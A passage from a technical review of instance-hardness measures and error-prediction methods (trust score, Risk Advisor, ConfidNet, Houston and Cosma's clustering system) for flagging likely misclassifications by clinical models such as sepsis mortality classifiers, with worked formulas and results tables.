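- Class likelihood is P(ŷ) × P(x₁ | ŷ) × … × P(xₙ | ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted class and x₁ to xₙ are the feature values. Smith and colleagues leave out the first factor, how common the class is, so as not to penalize members of rare classes. With that factor included, an "ill" prediction gets a lower likelihood when illness is rare.

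The fourth measure, the distance to the nearest cluster center, doesn't depend on the prediction. The k-means clustering algorithm divides the training cases into as many clusters as there are classes, without using their labels, and the measure is the straight-line distance from the new case to the nearest cluster's center. It is meant to detect cases unlike the training data. But with two classes there are only two centers, so a patient in a compact group that is well represented in the training data but far from both centers would also get a high score.

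Replacing the true class with the predicted one changes which cases look hard. With two classes, the neighbors' disagreement with the prediction equals their disagreement with the true class if the prediction is right, and 1 minus that disagreement if it is wrong. For example, a patient might die although four of the five most similar patients survived. By Smith and colleagues' measure this is a hard case, at 4/5. But a classifier will probably predict survival, and disagreement with that prediction is only 1/5, so the wrong prediction looks safe. The 2.3% of cases that all nine algorithms misclassified are likely to include many of this kind.

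The measure is more useful when a prediction contradicts the neighbors. If the model predicts death for a patient whose five nearest neighbors all survived, disagreement is 5/5, and the doctor has a reason to review the case.

### How mixed the similar cases are

Houston and Cosma use neither the true class nor the predicted one in most of their measures. They find the training cases most similar to the new patient and compute how mixed their classes are, using a statistic that other researchers developed for class imbalance:

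D = −2 × Σ m_c × ln(b_c / p_c)

The sum is over the classes. m_c is the number of similar cases in class c, p_c is their share, and b_c is the share each class would have if all classes were equally common, which is 1/2 with two classes. For the five neighbors, three ill and two well:

D = −2 × [3 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 2 × ln(0.5 / 0.4)] = 0.20

The maximum value, −2 × 5 × ln(0.5 / 1) = 6.93, occurs when all five neighbors belong to one class. Dividing 0.20 by this maximum gives a normalized value of 0.03, where 0 means an even split and 1 means no diversity.

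| Ill and well among the five neighbors | Disagreement with the prediction "ill" | D | Normalized D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 1 |
| 4 and 1 | 1/5 | 1.93 | 0.28 |
| 3 and 2 | 2/5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 3 | 3/5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 4 | 4/5 | 1.93 | 0.28 |
| 0 and 5 | 1 | 6.93 | 1 |

In the last row, all five neighbors contradict the prediction, but the diversity statistic makes the case look as easy as the one in the first row because the neighbors agree with each other. Since the statistic doesn't depend on the prediction, it can be computed before the classifier makes one and has the same value for every classifier.

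Normalizing also hides how many cases the figure is based on. With 100 similar patients, 60 ill and 40 well, D is 4.03, but the normalized value is still 0.03. D is a standard statistic for testing whether two classes are equally common, and values above 3.84 are evidence against this at the usual 5% level. D is just above this threshold for the 100 patients and far below it for the five. Even if each neighbor had only a 20% risk of being ill, at least three out of five would be ill about 6% of the time.

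### Houston and Cosma's six measures

k-diverse neighbors is the normalized statistic for the k nearest training cases, as in the table. To a clinician it means that patients who resembled this one overall had mixed outcomes. The result depends on what counts as similar. Urine output in milliliters can run into the thousands, whereas lactate is usually a small number. Without rescaling, urine output would decide almost alone which patients are neighbors.

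Disjunct size here is exactly as Smith and colleagues defined it. If a new patient lands in a leaf with four training cases and the largest leaf has 151, the disjunct size is (4 − 1)/(151 − 1), or 0.02. A value this low means the tree used an unusually specific combination of findings to place this patient, so only a few earlier patients are directly comparable.

Disjunct class diversity applies the diversity statistic to a leaf of a pruned tree. A leaf with 30 patients, of whom 18 died and 12 survived, gets a normalized value of 0.03, the same as a 3–2 split. Patients in a leaf are alike only in the features on the path to it, such as lactate and age. Clinically, this means that patients who matched on the most informative findings still had different outcomes.

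Outlierness compares how crowded the data are around the patient and around the patient's neighbors:

OL(x) = (average density at the neighboring cases) / (density at x)

The neighborhood S has three kinds of member: the k cases nearest to x, the cases that have x among their own k nearest, and the cases that share a near neighbor with x. The density is

p(x) = 1 / (|S| + 1) × Σ K((X − x) / h) / h^N

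where the sum covers x and every case X in the neighborhood, K is a bell-shaped weight that falls with distance, h sets its width and N is the number of features. If the average density is 0.06 at the neighbors and 0.02 at the patient, outlierness is 3. A doctor can read this as "we have seen few patients like this one".

An unusual patient isn't necessarily hard to classify. Someone with a far higher lactate than anyone in the training data is an outlier, but may be obviously at high risk. Houston and Cosma found that outlierness raised the odds of error for one classifier, lowered them for three and made no significant difference for five.

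Class-level outlierness addresses this by computing the score separately against each class. Suppose a patient's outlierness is 1 among earlier deaths and 3 among survivors. These scores are 25% and 75% of their total, and the diversity formula gives a normalized value of 0.19. The patient resembles those who died more than those who survived, which helps a classifier. A patient who scored 2 in both groups would have a value of 0, and earlier cases would give little guidance because the patient is equally unusual in both.

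Evidence conflict examines the features one at a time. For each feature, let f_c be the density of the patient's value within the predicted class and f_r its density within another class. The conflicting evidence degree is

- 1 − f_r / f_c if the value is more typical of the predicted class
- f_c / f_r − 1 if it is more typical of the other class

For categories such as blood group, f is the share of the class in the same category as the case. Suppose the classifier predicts that a patient will die. The patient's lactate has a density of 0.20 among deaths and 0.05 among survivors, which gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Urine output has densities of 0.10 and 0.20, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Each result is weighted by how well the feature separates the classes. The weight is the feature's Fisher's discriminant ratio (the squared gap between the class means divided by the spread within the classes) relative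 to the best feature's ratio. With weights of 1 for lactate and 0.6 for urine output, the total is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. If there are more than two classes, the measure compares the predicted class with each of the others and keeps the largest total.

In clinical terms, some findings point toward death and others toward survival. A sum can't fully express this, because two equally strong findings on opposite sides add up to 0, and so do two findings that carry no information. Houston and Cosma describe earlier work by Sharma and Bilgic that distinguishes conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence. A doctor might weigh the findings again if the evidence conflicts and order another test if it is insufficient.

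### Loose ends in the definitions

Houston and Cosma announce seven measures but define only six. The seventh, the distance to the hyperplane (a flat boundary between the classes), appears only in their results, and they don't give a formula or say which model was used to find the boundary. Patients closer to the boundary were misclassified more often, but another team would have to guess how to compute the distance.

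The direction of the diversity scale is also inconsistent. By the printed formula, a higher value of k-diverse neighbors means less diversity, but Houston and Cosma interpret a higher value as more diversity in their results and link it to more errors. The same reversal affects disjunct class diversity and class-level outlierness. The simplest explanation is that the software used one minus the printed value, but they do not describe such a step. Evidence conflict has a similar problem, because positive terms in its formula mean support for the predicted class. A high total should therefore mean little conflict, but they interpret it as a lot of conflict.

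Evidence conflict also depends on the classifier, although Houston and Cosma present their measures as class-independent. If one model predicts "dies" for the patient above and another predicts "survives", the total is 0.45 for the first and −0.45 for the second. A hospital can still compute the measure for a finished product, because it needs only the predicted label, not the model's probability or inner workings.

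Some measures that ignore the classifier are close to predictions from simpler models. A nearest-neighbor classifier uses the class mix among the nearest neighbors as its probability, and a decision tree uses the class mix in a leaf. König and colleagues compute class likelihood with a naive Bayes classifier. These measures can therefore reveal an error only where the simpler model captures something that the main one missed, as with the model whose predicted risk could only rise with temperature. Outlierness, disjunct size and the distance to a cluster center instead describe how much comparable data there is.

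Among the six measures, only disjunct size and disjunct class diversity, which both come from trees, had a notable rank correlation (−0.60). Because the measures overlap little, later work often combines several into one score. *Relating Instance Hardness to Classification Performance in a Dataset* instead uses hardness measures to place every case in a data set on a two-dimensional map, where a developer can see which groups are difficult.

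### Overlap, rarity and wrong labels

Two patients' cases may be equally hard but need different remedies, because class overlap adds to aleatoric uncertainty, while a lack of similar cases adds to epistemic uncertainty. Wrong labels in the training data are a third cause of hardness, and the remedy is to correct them or allow for the errors.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, sort hard training cases into three categories:

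- Mislabeled cases have ordinary features and the wrong class. The errors may be uniformly random, depend on the true class, or depend on the individual case, as when someone labels a car as a truck, which is a more likely slip than labeling it as a dog.
- Out-of-distribution cases have features that the population would not produce. In a hospital, one example is a lactate value entered in the wrong unit.
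- Atypical cases are genuine but rare, like the patient with sepsis and a rare metabolic disease.

Seedat and colleagues suggest that developers may want to filter out anomalies but should keep atypical cases and perhaps collect more of them. The mistyped lactate and the rare disease can both produce a high outlierness score, so a doctor can't tell from the score which one she is looking at.

One benchmark tests 13 methods for scoring hardness by altering known cases in image and tabular data sets. For example, it changes the labels of some handwritten digits, adds noise to images, and shifts others so that part of the picture is cut off. It then checks whether each method gives the altered cases the highest scores. The tests cover eight types of hardness and more than 14,000 combinations of settings. The methods found random label errors and wholly unrelated images more easily than atypical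 images or label errors that depended on the case. Methods that track a network's confidence in each case during training did best overall. A method based on distance to typical examples did very well on case-dependent label errors. Performance generally fell considerably as the share of altered cases grew.

These results apply only partly to a new patient. The methods score labeled training cases, mostly by observing training, and Seedat and colleagues state that none of the methods can identify which type of hardness is present. Their three types also leave out class overlap, the main cause of hardness in Smith and colleagues' data.

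Overlap and wrong labels are especially easy to confuse. Suppose all five neighbors of a patient were ill, but the records list one of them as healthy. The normalized diversity value drops from 1 to 0.28, as it would if that neighbor really had been healthy. The confusion remains even when the true class is supposedly known. Houston and Cosma use a rule from earlier work to pick out cases that "should be misclassified". A case qualifies if another class has a higher likelihood than its own and it meets one of two further conditions. Either more than 80% of its neighbors disagree with its label, or it is alone in its leaf of the unpruned tree and in the minority in its leaf of the pruned one. Both a patient who died unexpectedly and a survivor wrongly recorded as dead can meet this rule.

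Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, study how label errors affect individual predictions. They define regret as a mismatch between the mistakes a model appears to make, judged by the recorded labels, and the mistakes it really makes. (Franc and Paplham use "regret" for a different quantity, the excess over the lowest achievable loss.) When there are two classes and the model is trained as if the labels were correct, a mismatch occurs exactly when the recorded label is wrong. The expected regret for a case is therefore the probability that its recorded label is wrong, given that label and the rest of the case's record.

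One example is a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of all patients get a wrong label, but they could be any of the 91% who tested negative. Training methods that correct for a known noise rate can make a model accurate on average, but they don't show which patients were mislabeled.

To find the cases most exposed to it, Nagaraj and colleagues estimate a quantity they call ambiguity:

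1. Specify how often labels are wrong, for example 10% of positive cases.
2. Use this to draw a random set of labels to flip, and discard draws that are very unlikely, such as one that flips 30% of labels when the noise rate is 10%.
3. Flip those labels and train a new model on the result.
4. Repeat the process many times. The ambiguity of a case is how often the new model's prediction differs from the case's label in that round.

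The estimate requires a correct description of the label noise, and the theory assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Ambiguity uses the case's recorded label, so it applies to training cases. But a hospital could run the retrained models on a new patient and count how often they disagree, to see whether the prediction depends on a few doubtful labels.

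## Turning hardness into an estimated chance of error

If a patient's neighbors have a normalized diversity of 0.03, the doctor knows that similar patients had mixed outcomes, but not whether forecasts for such patients are wrong one time in ten or one in three. She also doesn't know how much it matters that this patient is an outlier. Developers usually answer both questions by studying the classifier's past mistakes.

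### Learning from marked answers

The common recipe has four steps:

1. Hold out some labeled cases and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Run the classifier on the held-out cases and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Compute the hardness measures for these cases without using their true classes.
4. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict the mark from the measures.

For a new patient, the hospital computes the hardness measures, and the error predictor estimates the chance of error from them. Because "right" and "wrong" are two classes, any ordinary classification method can serve as the error predictor. König and colleagues trace the idea to the grading classifiers of Seewald and Fürnkranz (2001). A grading classifier learns from the same right-or-wrong marks, but its inputs are the original features, such as age and lactate, rather than hardness measures.

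The marks have to come from held-out cases because classifiers make fewer mistakes on the cases they were trained on. In the extreme, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training case gets all its training cases right, since each one is its own nearest neighbor. An error predictor trained on those marks would have no mistakes to learn from and would rate every new patient as safe. The hardness measures need the same precaution, so a case must not count among its own neighbors. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) therefore splits the training data into three parts: one for the classifier, one for the error predictor and one for choosing settings.

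If a classifier is wrong on 5% of patients, though, holding out 1,000 patients gives only 50 mistakes to learn from and removes 1,000 cases from the classifier's training data. Cross-validation makes better use of the data by holding out each part in turn.

### Houston and Cosma's system

Houston and Cosma use nested cross-validation. They divide the 4,559 sepsis patients into five parts of about 912 and keep one for the final test. They leave out each of the other four parts in turn, train and tune the classifier on the remaining three, and mark its answers on the part left out. They also compute the measures for the left-out patients by comparing them only with patients in the three training parts. After four rounds, about 3,650 patients have a set of measures and a mark. Houston and Cosma then retrain the classifier on all four parts and use it to make predictions for the test patients.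 They run the whole procedure five times, using each part once as the test set.

The error predictor also learns from a "knowledge base" of cases from other tasks, including 18,020 real cases from 27 public medical data sets on subjects such as thyroid disease, heart failure and Parkinson's disease. Public data sets can be too similar to one another and unlike the problems hospitals face, so Houston and Cosma add an equal number of synthetic cases. Their generator scatters labeled points at random and moves them using rules adapted from simulations of flocking birds. A search algorithm adjusts the rules until the classes are about as hard to separate as the user requested.

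Houston and Cosma train the same kind of classifier on each of these data sets and record the measures and marks as before. The record for a thyroid patient then has the same format as one for a sepsis patient, with a short list of measures and a mark.

Houston and Cosma compared 48 ways of selecting cases from this collection, varying how many they used, how closely the cases resembled the current patient, and whether they were real or synthetic. Using 2,000 cases instead of 100 raised the average error AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.75. Synthetic cases alone did at least as well as real cases alone. They settled on 2,000 cases from the whole collection, and included real ones to "retain some reality", not because the tests favored them.

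The error predictor is a form of clustering called weighted fuzzy c-means. Each case is a point whose coordinates are its hardness measures, and the algorithm places a chosen number of cluster centers among the points. Unlike ordinary clustering, which assigns each case to one cluster, fuzzy clustering gives each case a degree of membership in every cluster, with the memberships adding up to 1. In the most common version, membership is inversely proportional to the squared distance to the center. For example, a patient at distances 1, 1.87 and 2.65 from three centers has memberships of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

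The weights stretch or shrink the coordinates before clustering. If k-diverse neighbors has a large weight and outlierness a small one, two patients with equally mixed neighbors end up close together even if only one is an outlier. Bayesian optimization chooses the weights and the number of clusters. It tries some settings, models how performance depends on them, and uses that model to pick the next settings. Performance is the product of the error AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and an odds ratio for how strongly the estimate is associated with actual errors.

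Each cluster then gets an error rate, which is the share of its cases that the classifier got wrong. The estimate for a new patient is the average of these rates, weighted by membership. Suppose the three clusters above have error rates of 5%, 30% and 60%:

risk = 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 3.5% + 6% + 6% = 15.5%

The patient barely belongs to the hardest cluster, yet that cluster adds as much to the estimate as the middle one. With these clusters, every patient's estimate must fall between 5% and 60%.

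The 15.5% may not be a calibrated probability. The optimization selects settings mainly for how well they separate wrong answers from right ones, and many of the cases behind the cluster rates come from diseases other than sepsis. If the classifier was wrong on 25% of the knowledge base but only 18% of sepsis patients, the estimates will tend to be too high. A hospital should check them against its own outcomes before using a fixed cut-off such as 20%.

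Because the inputs are hardness measures, they can also be used to explain an estimate. Houston and Cosma use SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from its inputs, to show which measures raised or lowered a patient's risk.

### One data set or many

König and colleagues use a simpler split. They train the classifier on 56% of a data set, mark its answers on another 19% to train the error predictor, and test both on the remaining 25%. An automated machine-learning package chooses both models, but they limit the classifier to random forests and gradient boosting. The error predictor's inputs are the four measures described earlier, with or without the classifier's probability. They optimize it for F1 score on wrong answers, so it learns to flag errors rather than estimate an exact probability.

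In a data set of 1,000 cases, the 19% is 190 cases. If the classifier got 10% of those wrong, the error predictor would have 19 mistakes to learn from. König and colleagues had to drop some data sets because the classifier made fewer than five mistakes on the test cases.

They therefore also trained the error predictor on the marked cases of 44 data sets combined and applied it to the 45th, repeating this for each data set. This would be impossible with the original features, because loan applications have no lactate value. But having three of the five nearest cases contradict the prediction means much the same for a loan as for a patient. Some measures transfer less well. For example, the distance to the nearest cluster center depends on the number of features and their units, so a value of 4 could be ordinary in one data set and extreme in another.

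An error predictor trained on other data sets could work in a hospital that has not yet marked any forecasts as right or wrong. The hospital would still need its own labeled patients to find each new patient's neighbors.

### Comparing distances to the classes

The trust score needs no marked answers at all. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compute it from labeled cases and the predicted class:

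1. Within each class, find how large a circle around each case must be to take in ten cases of that class. Drop a chosen share of the cases, starting with those that need the largest circles.
2. Find the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining case of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining case of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

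Suppose a new patient is at distance 2 from the nearest remaining survivor and distance 1 from the nearest remaining patient who died. If the model predicts survival, the trust score is 1/2 = 0.5. If it predicts death, the score is 2/1 = 2. A score below 1 means the patient is closer to another class than to the predicted one.

The first step prevents a single odd record from deciding the score. A survivor wrongly recorded as dead will usually lie among other survivors, far from most recorded deaths, so the filter is likely to remove that record.

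Dividing one distance by the other hides how far the patient is from both classes. A patient at distances 40 and 20 gets the same score as one at distances 2 and 1, even though the data contain nobody like the first patient. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2022), in *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning*, likewise object that the trust score does not reflect gaps in the training data.

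Jiang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that when the score is high, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which uses the true probabilities. When the score is low, the two probably disagree. But even the best possible classifier is wrong 45% of the time for patients whose true risk of death is 0.45, because it predicts that they will survive. As Jiang and colleagues point out, their theorem is about detecting unreasonable predictions and does not guarantee that the score detects errors.

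The result also depends on how the developer measures distance. Jiang and colleagues found that distances generally worked better when measured in the later layers of a neural network than on the raw inputs, and that the method did worse with many features. A hospital would again need marked answers to turn a trust score of 0.5 into a chance of error.

### Whether the classifier was right on similar cases

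In *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction*, Nicora, Rios and colleagues (2022) accept a prediction only if the new case resembles the training data (the density principle) and the classifier performed well on the most similar cases (the local fit principle).

For the density test, they find the training cases at the borders of each class on every feature. They then count the features on which the new case falls outside these borders:

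density reliability = 1 − (features outside the borders) / (all features)

A sepsis patient who falls outside the range on two of eleven variables gets a score of 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. The test checks one variable at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations. A patient whose age, lactate and urine output are each ordinary would pass even if no earlier patient had all three values together.

The local fit test computes the classifier's accuracy or F1 score on the k labeled cases nearest to the new one. If the classifier was right on six of the ten nearest patients and the user requires 80% accuracy, the new prediction counts as unreliable. The neighbors can come from the training data or a separate validation set. Validation cases are safer, since a classifier may be right on nearly all its training cases.

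This test can give a different result from measures of mixed outcomes. Suppose five of a patient's ten neighbors died and five survived, but the classifier predicted all ten correctly because lactate separated the two groups. The patient would get the highest possible hardness score under k-diverse neighbors, even though the prediction would count as reliable under local fit. Local fit is closer to what the doctor wants to know, but ten neighbors are a small sample. A classifier that is right on 80% of patients everywhere would still get six or fewer of the ten right about 12% of the time.

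For continuous scores such as density reliability, Nicora and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates correct predictions from incorrect ones in labelled cases. The user sets the threshold for local fit. The method classifies each prediction as reliable or unreliable, and the doctor can see which test an unreliable prediction failed.

### Splitting the risk by source

Lahoti and colleagues' Risk Advisor consists of ten models, each of which uses the original features to estimate the chance that the classifier's answer is wrong. Each model combines many small decision trees. The models start from different random seeds and build their trees on random subsets of the data, so they tend to disagree where the data are sparse.

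The Risk Advisor uses entropy, a measure of doubt that is 0 when a probability is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at a probability of 0.5. It makes three calculations:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ten models' average error probability.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the ten models' separate entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose two patients each have an average error probability of 0.5 across ten models. For the first, all ten models give 0.5, so the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. For the second, five models give 0.1 and five give 0.9. Each of these values has an entropy of 0.47, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 and the epistemic part is 0.53.

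These figures measure the error predictor's uncertainty about whether the classifier is wrong, but Lahoti and colleagues use them to describe the classifier's own uncertainty. This makes sense with two classes, because once the classifier has predicted "survives", uncertainty about the outcome is the same as uncertainty about whether the prediction is correct. Both models are also trained on the same patients, so they share the same gaps in their data.

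Lahoti and colleagues recommend abstaining and passing the case to a person when aleatoric uncertainty is high, and collecting more cases of that kind when epistemic uncertainty is high. A high error probability means that the mistakes follow a pattern, as with the earlier model whose predicted risk could only rise with temperature. A more flexible classifier is the remedy there.

The overall risk score is the average error probability plus the total uncertainty. The score depends only on the average error probability, so splitting the uncertainty into two parts cannot change how patients are ranked unless the user gives the parts different weights. The score also peaks at an error probability of 2/3 and then falls, so a patient with an error probability of 0.95 scores 1.24, while one with 0.5 scores 1.50. Error probabilities above 2/3 should be uncommon with a good classifier, but those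 are the answers that most need to be withheld. Ranking by the error probability alone would avoid this problem.

The Risk Advisor also differs from the usual method by learning from the mistakes the classifier makes on its own training data. The hospital doesn't have to hold out any cases, but a classifier that has nearly memorized its training data makes few mistakes there for the ten models to learn from. Because its inputs are the original features, a Risk Advisor for sepsis can't be used for loans or at a hospital that records different variables.

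### Reading a neural network's layers

A neural network converts its input into new sets of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces class probabilities. An error predictor can use these numbers as its inputs. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) attaches a small five-layer network, ConfidNet, to the layer just before the output. ConfidNet produces a number between 0 and 1.

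ConfidNet learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, rather than whether the classifier was right. For a single model, this probability is one minus the instance hardness defined by Smith and colleagues. The classifier's answer must be right if the true class got more than 1/2, and wrong if it got less than 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With two classes, both limits are 1/2, so the true-class probability separates right from wrong answers perfectly, apart from exact ties. For a new case, ConfidNet can only estimate this probability, because the true class is unknown.

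With three or more classes, the values between the limits are ambiguous. For example, when the true class gets 0.4, the answer is right if two other classes get 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* criticizes the target for this reason and proposes a different one. Still, Corbière and colleagues got better results on two image data sets with the true-class probability than with right-or-wrong marks. They suggest that the probability carries more information about each case, which helps when mistakes are rare.

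Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet in two stages. They first train it while keeping the classifier fixed, then adjust a copy of the classifier's earlier layers to suit ConfidNet. Because they adjust only a copy, the classifier's answers don't change. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports that adding more layers to ConfidNet made no difference.

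Corbière and colleagues also trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of images instead of the classifier's own training images, and the results were worse in five of six comparisons. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors fell from 57% to 33%. The digit classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the small held-out set contained no more mistakes than the training set. Held-out images gave slightly better results only on a set of photographs in 100 classes, where the classifier was 96% accurate on training images but 66% accurate on held-out ones.

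Held-out marks therefore matter most when the classifier does much better on its training data than on new cases. When the gap is small, the larger number of training mistakes can be more useful. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* adds a third source of mistakes by altering correctly classified images until the classifier's answer changes. These artificial mistakes lie close to the border between classes, so they may not resemble cases where the classifier is confidently wrong.

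In *ViLU* (2025), Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, including Thome, extend the approach to vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The error predictor receives numerical representations of the image and the chosen description, along with a summary of all the candidate descriptions that depends on the image, so it can take into account whether another description fits almost as well. It learns directly from whether each classification was right or wrong. It needs these representations but no direct access to the model that produced them.

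### What a model-dependent score loses

A score based on one network's layers can reflect that network's weaknesses, but it is harder to reuse. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the numbers in its layers take on new meanings and the error predictor must be retrained too. A hospital whose supplier provides only the predicted class cannot build this kind of predictor. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes another group of methods, which train the classifier and its failure detection together and so require even more control over the classifier.

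The numbers in a network's layers also have no clinical meaning. A doctor can act on "similar patients had mixed outcomes" but not on "the 212th value was high". Houston and Cosma say that scores of this kind are also less useful for choosing between classifiers. But their own final estimate still depends on the classifier, because its mistakes determine how the cases are marked.

Finally, measures taken from a network's layers may add little to its probabilities. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) examines distances inside a network between images. Most of these distances reflect how well the classes separate, and the network's last layer has already used that information to compute the probabilities. If the network has discarded a detail that distinguishes two patients, no score from its later layers can recover it, though a measure that uses the original features still can.

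| Design | Needs access to | Needs marked answers? | Transfers between data sets? | Gives reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering system of Houston and Cosma | Labeled cases, predicted class, and a way to train the same kind of classifier on other data | Yes | Partly: other data sets supply some of the cases | Yes: which measures raised or lowered the risk |
| Error predictor of König and colleagues | Labeled cases, predicted class and a set of other classifiers | Yes, but they can come from other data sets | Yes | Only through the values of the measures |
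| Trust score of Jiang and colleagues | Labeled cases and predicted class | No | No: computed afresh for each data set | No |
| Risk Advisor of Lahoti and colleagues | Training data and the classifier's answers on them | Yes, from the training data | No | Partly: the source of the risk |
| Pointwise reliability of Nicora and colleagues | Labeled cases and the classifier's answers on them | Yes | No: computed afresh for each data set | Partly: which test the prediction failed |
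| ConfidNet of Corbière and colleagues | Labeled cases, the network's inner layers and its probabilities | No: uses the true-class probability instead | No | No |

A hospital that buys a sepsis model with only "dies" or "survives" as outputs could start with the trust score, using its own past patients as the labeled cases. If the manufacturer did not train the model on those patients' records, the hospital could also run the model on them and check its predictions against the actual outcomes. It could then use the results to train an error predictor. If the model is wrong on 5% of patients, the hospital would need to check about 2,000 predictions to find 100 mistakes. It could not build Houston and Cosma's full knowledge base, because that requires training the same kind of classifier on other data sets.

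## Tests on tabular data: hardness scores against predicted probabilities

An error predictor is worth building only if it finds mistakes that the classifier's own probabilities miss. Houston and Cosma, König and colleagues, and Lahoti and colleagues each tested this on tabular data, where every case is a row of values such as age and lactate. All three report that their method did better than the probabilities. The gain varied a lot between classifiers, and some of it came from comparing against weak baselines.

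### Which measures go with errors

Houston and Cosma first examined their hardness measures one at a time, on the 27 public medical data sets. These contain 31 prediction tasks, ranging from 80 to 3,163 cases. Five of the ten classifiers are simple: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a nearest-neighbor classifier, and linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class. The others are a support vector machine, a neural network, and three methods that combine many weak classifiers (random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost).

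For each classifier and measure, a logistic regression predicts whether an answer is wrong from that measure alone. This gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an error change when the measure rises by one standard deviation. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the odds of an error are 0.25. An odds ratio of 3 raises them to 0.75, a 43% chance, and an odds ratio of 0.4 lowers them to 0.1, a 9% chance.

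| Measure, and what a higher value means | Weakest association | Strongest association |
|---|---|---|
| k-diverse neighbors: more mixed classes among similar cases | 1.78 (support vector machine) | 2.99 (nearest neighbor) |
| Disjunct size: more cases in the same tree leaf | 0.59 (support vector machine) | 0.39 (logistic regression) |
| Disjunct class diversity: more mixed classes in the leaf | 1.81 (quadratic discriminant analysis) | 2.37 (XGBoost) |
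| Evidence conflict: features point to different classes | 1.60 (quadratic discriminant analysis) | 1.83 (logistic regression) |
| Distance to the hyperplane: further from the class boundary | 0.75 (support vector machine) | 0.64 (random forest) |
| Class-level outlierness: equally unusual in every class | 1.02 (AdaBoost) | 1.40 (support vector machine) |

The interval printed for the AdaBoost figure, 1.03 to 1.12, doesn't contain the figure, so one of them is probably a misprint. The highest odds ratio, 2.99, is partly a result of how a nearest-neighbor classifier works. It predicts by a vote among similar cases, so it is bound to be less accurate when those cases have different labels.

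The table omits outlierness because the direction of its effect depends on the classifier. Outlierness raised the odds of error only for logistic regression, with an odds ratio of 1.13, and lowered them for AdaBoost, quadratic discriminant analysis and the neural network. A hospital that has seen few patients like the current one therefore can't take that as a warning that the forecast is wrong.

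These odds ratios show little about what hardness adds to the predicted probability, because patients with mixed neighbors also tend to have probabilities near 0.5 and the regressions do not hold the probability constant. The cases are also less varied than the number of data sets suggests. One set of 1,700 heart-attack patients appears three times, with a different outcome to predict each time, and makes up 28% of the 18,020 cases. Together with the thyroid patients, it makes up 46%. Counting the same patients three times probably makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

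### The comparison on sepsis patients

The main test used the 4,559 sepsis patients, whom Houston and Cosma had held out when they designed the knowledge base. The baseline was the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the areas under the precision-recall curves and their reported improvement over chance.

| Classifier | Error rate | Error AUROC, hardness | Error AUROC, probability | Precision-recall area, hardness | Precision-recall area, probability |
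|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 21% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 25% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 22% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 24% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Nearest neighbor | 27% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AdaBoost | 27% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 20% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
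| Neural network | 23% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| XGBoost | 18% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 37% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The hardness score had a higher error AUROC than the predicted probabilities on eight classifiers, an equal one on XGBoost and a lower one on the support vector machine. Houston and Cosma count nine AUROC wins in their text. They also count eight wins by odds ratio, but their table shows seven. Their count of eight wins by precision-recall area is correct.

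The five simple classifiers gained between 0.06 and 0.13. Naive Bayes gained the most, as expected, because it treats features as independent. If two blood tests measure nearly the same thing, it counts the evidence twice and pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Random forest, the neural network and XGBoost gained 0.01 or nothing. With about 820 errors among the 4,559 patients, the error AUROC for XGBoost has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so differences this small could easily be chance. XGBoost also made the fewest errors here, and Hou and colleagues recommended it for these patients.

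The ten rows all use the same patients from one hospital, so they aren't ten independent tests. The test was "external" only in that these patients weren't used to choose the design. The final error predictor was trained on the sepsis cohort's own marked answers through cross-validation, and nobody tested it on patients from a second hospital.

Houston (2025) makes a more modest claim for the approach in his doctoral thesis, *Advancing healthcare AI*, than the 2023 paper, which reported that it outperformed predicted probabilities. He writes that its estimates depend less on the model's accuracy and calibration, with "comparable levels of discrimination". The sepsis figures don't show much greater independence. Across the ten classifiers, the error AUROC ranges from 0.61 to 0.79 for the hardness score and from 0.59 to 0.75 for the probabilities.

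### A weak baseline

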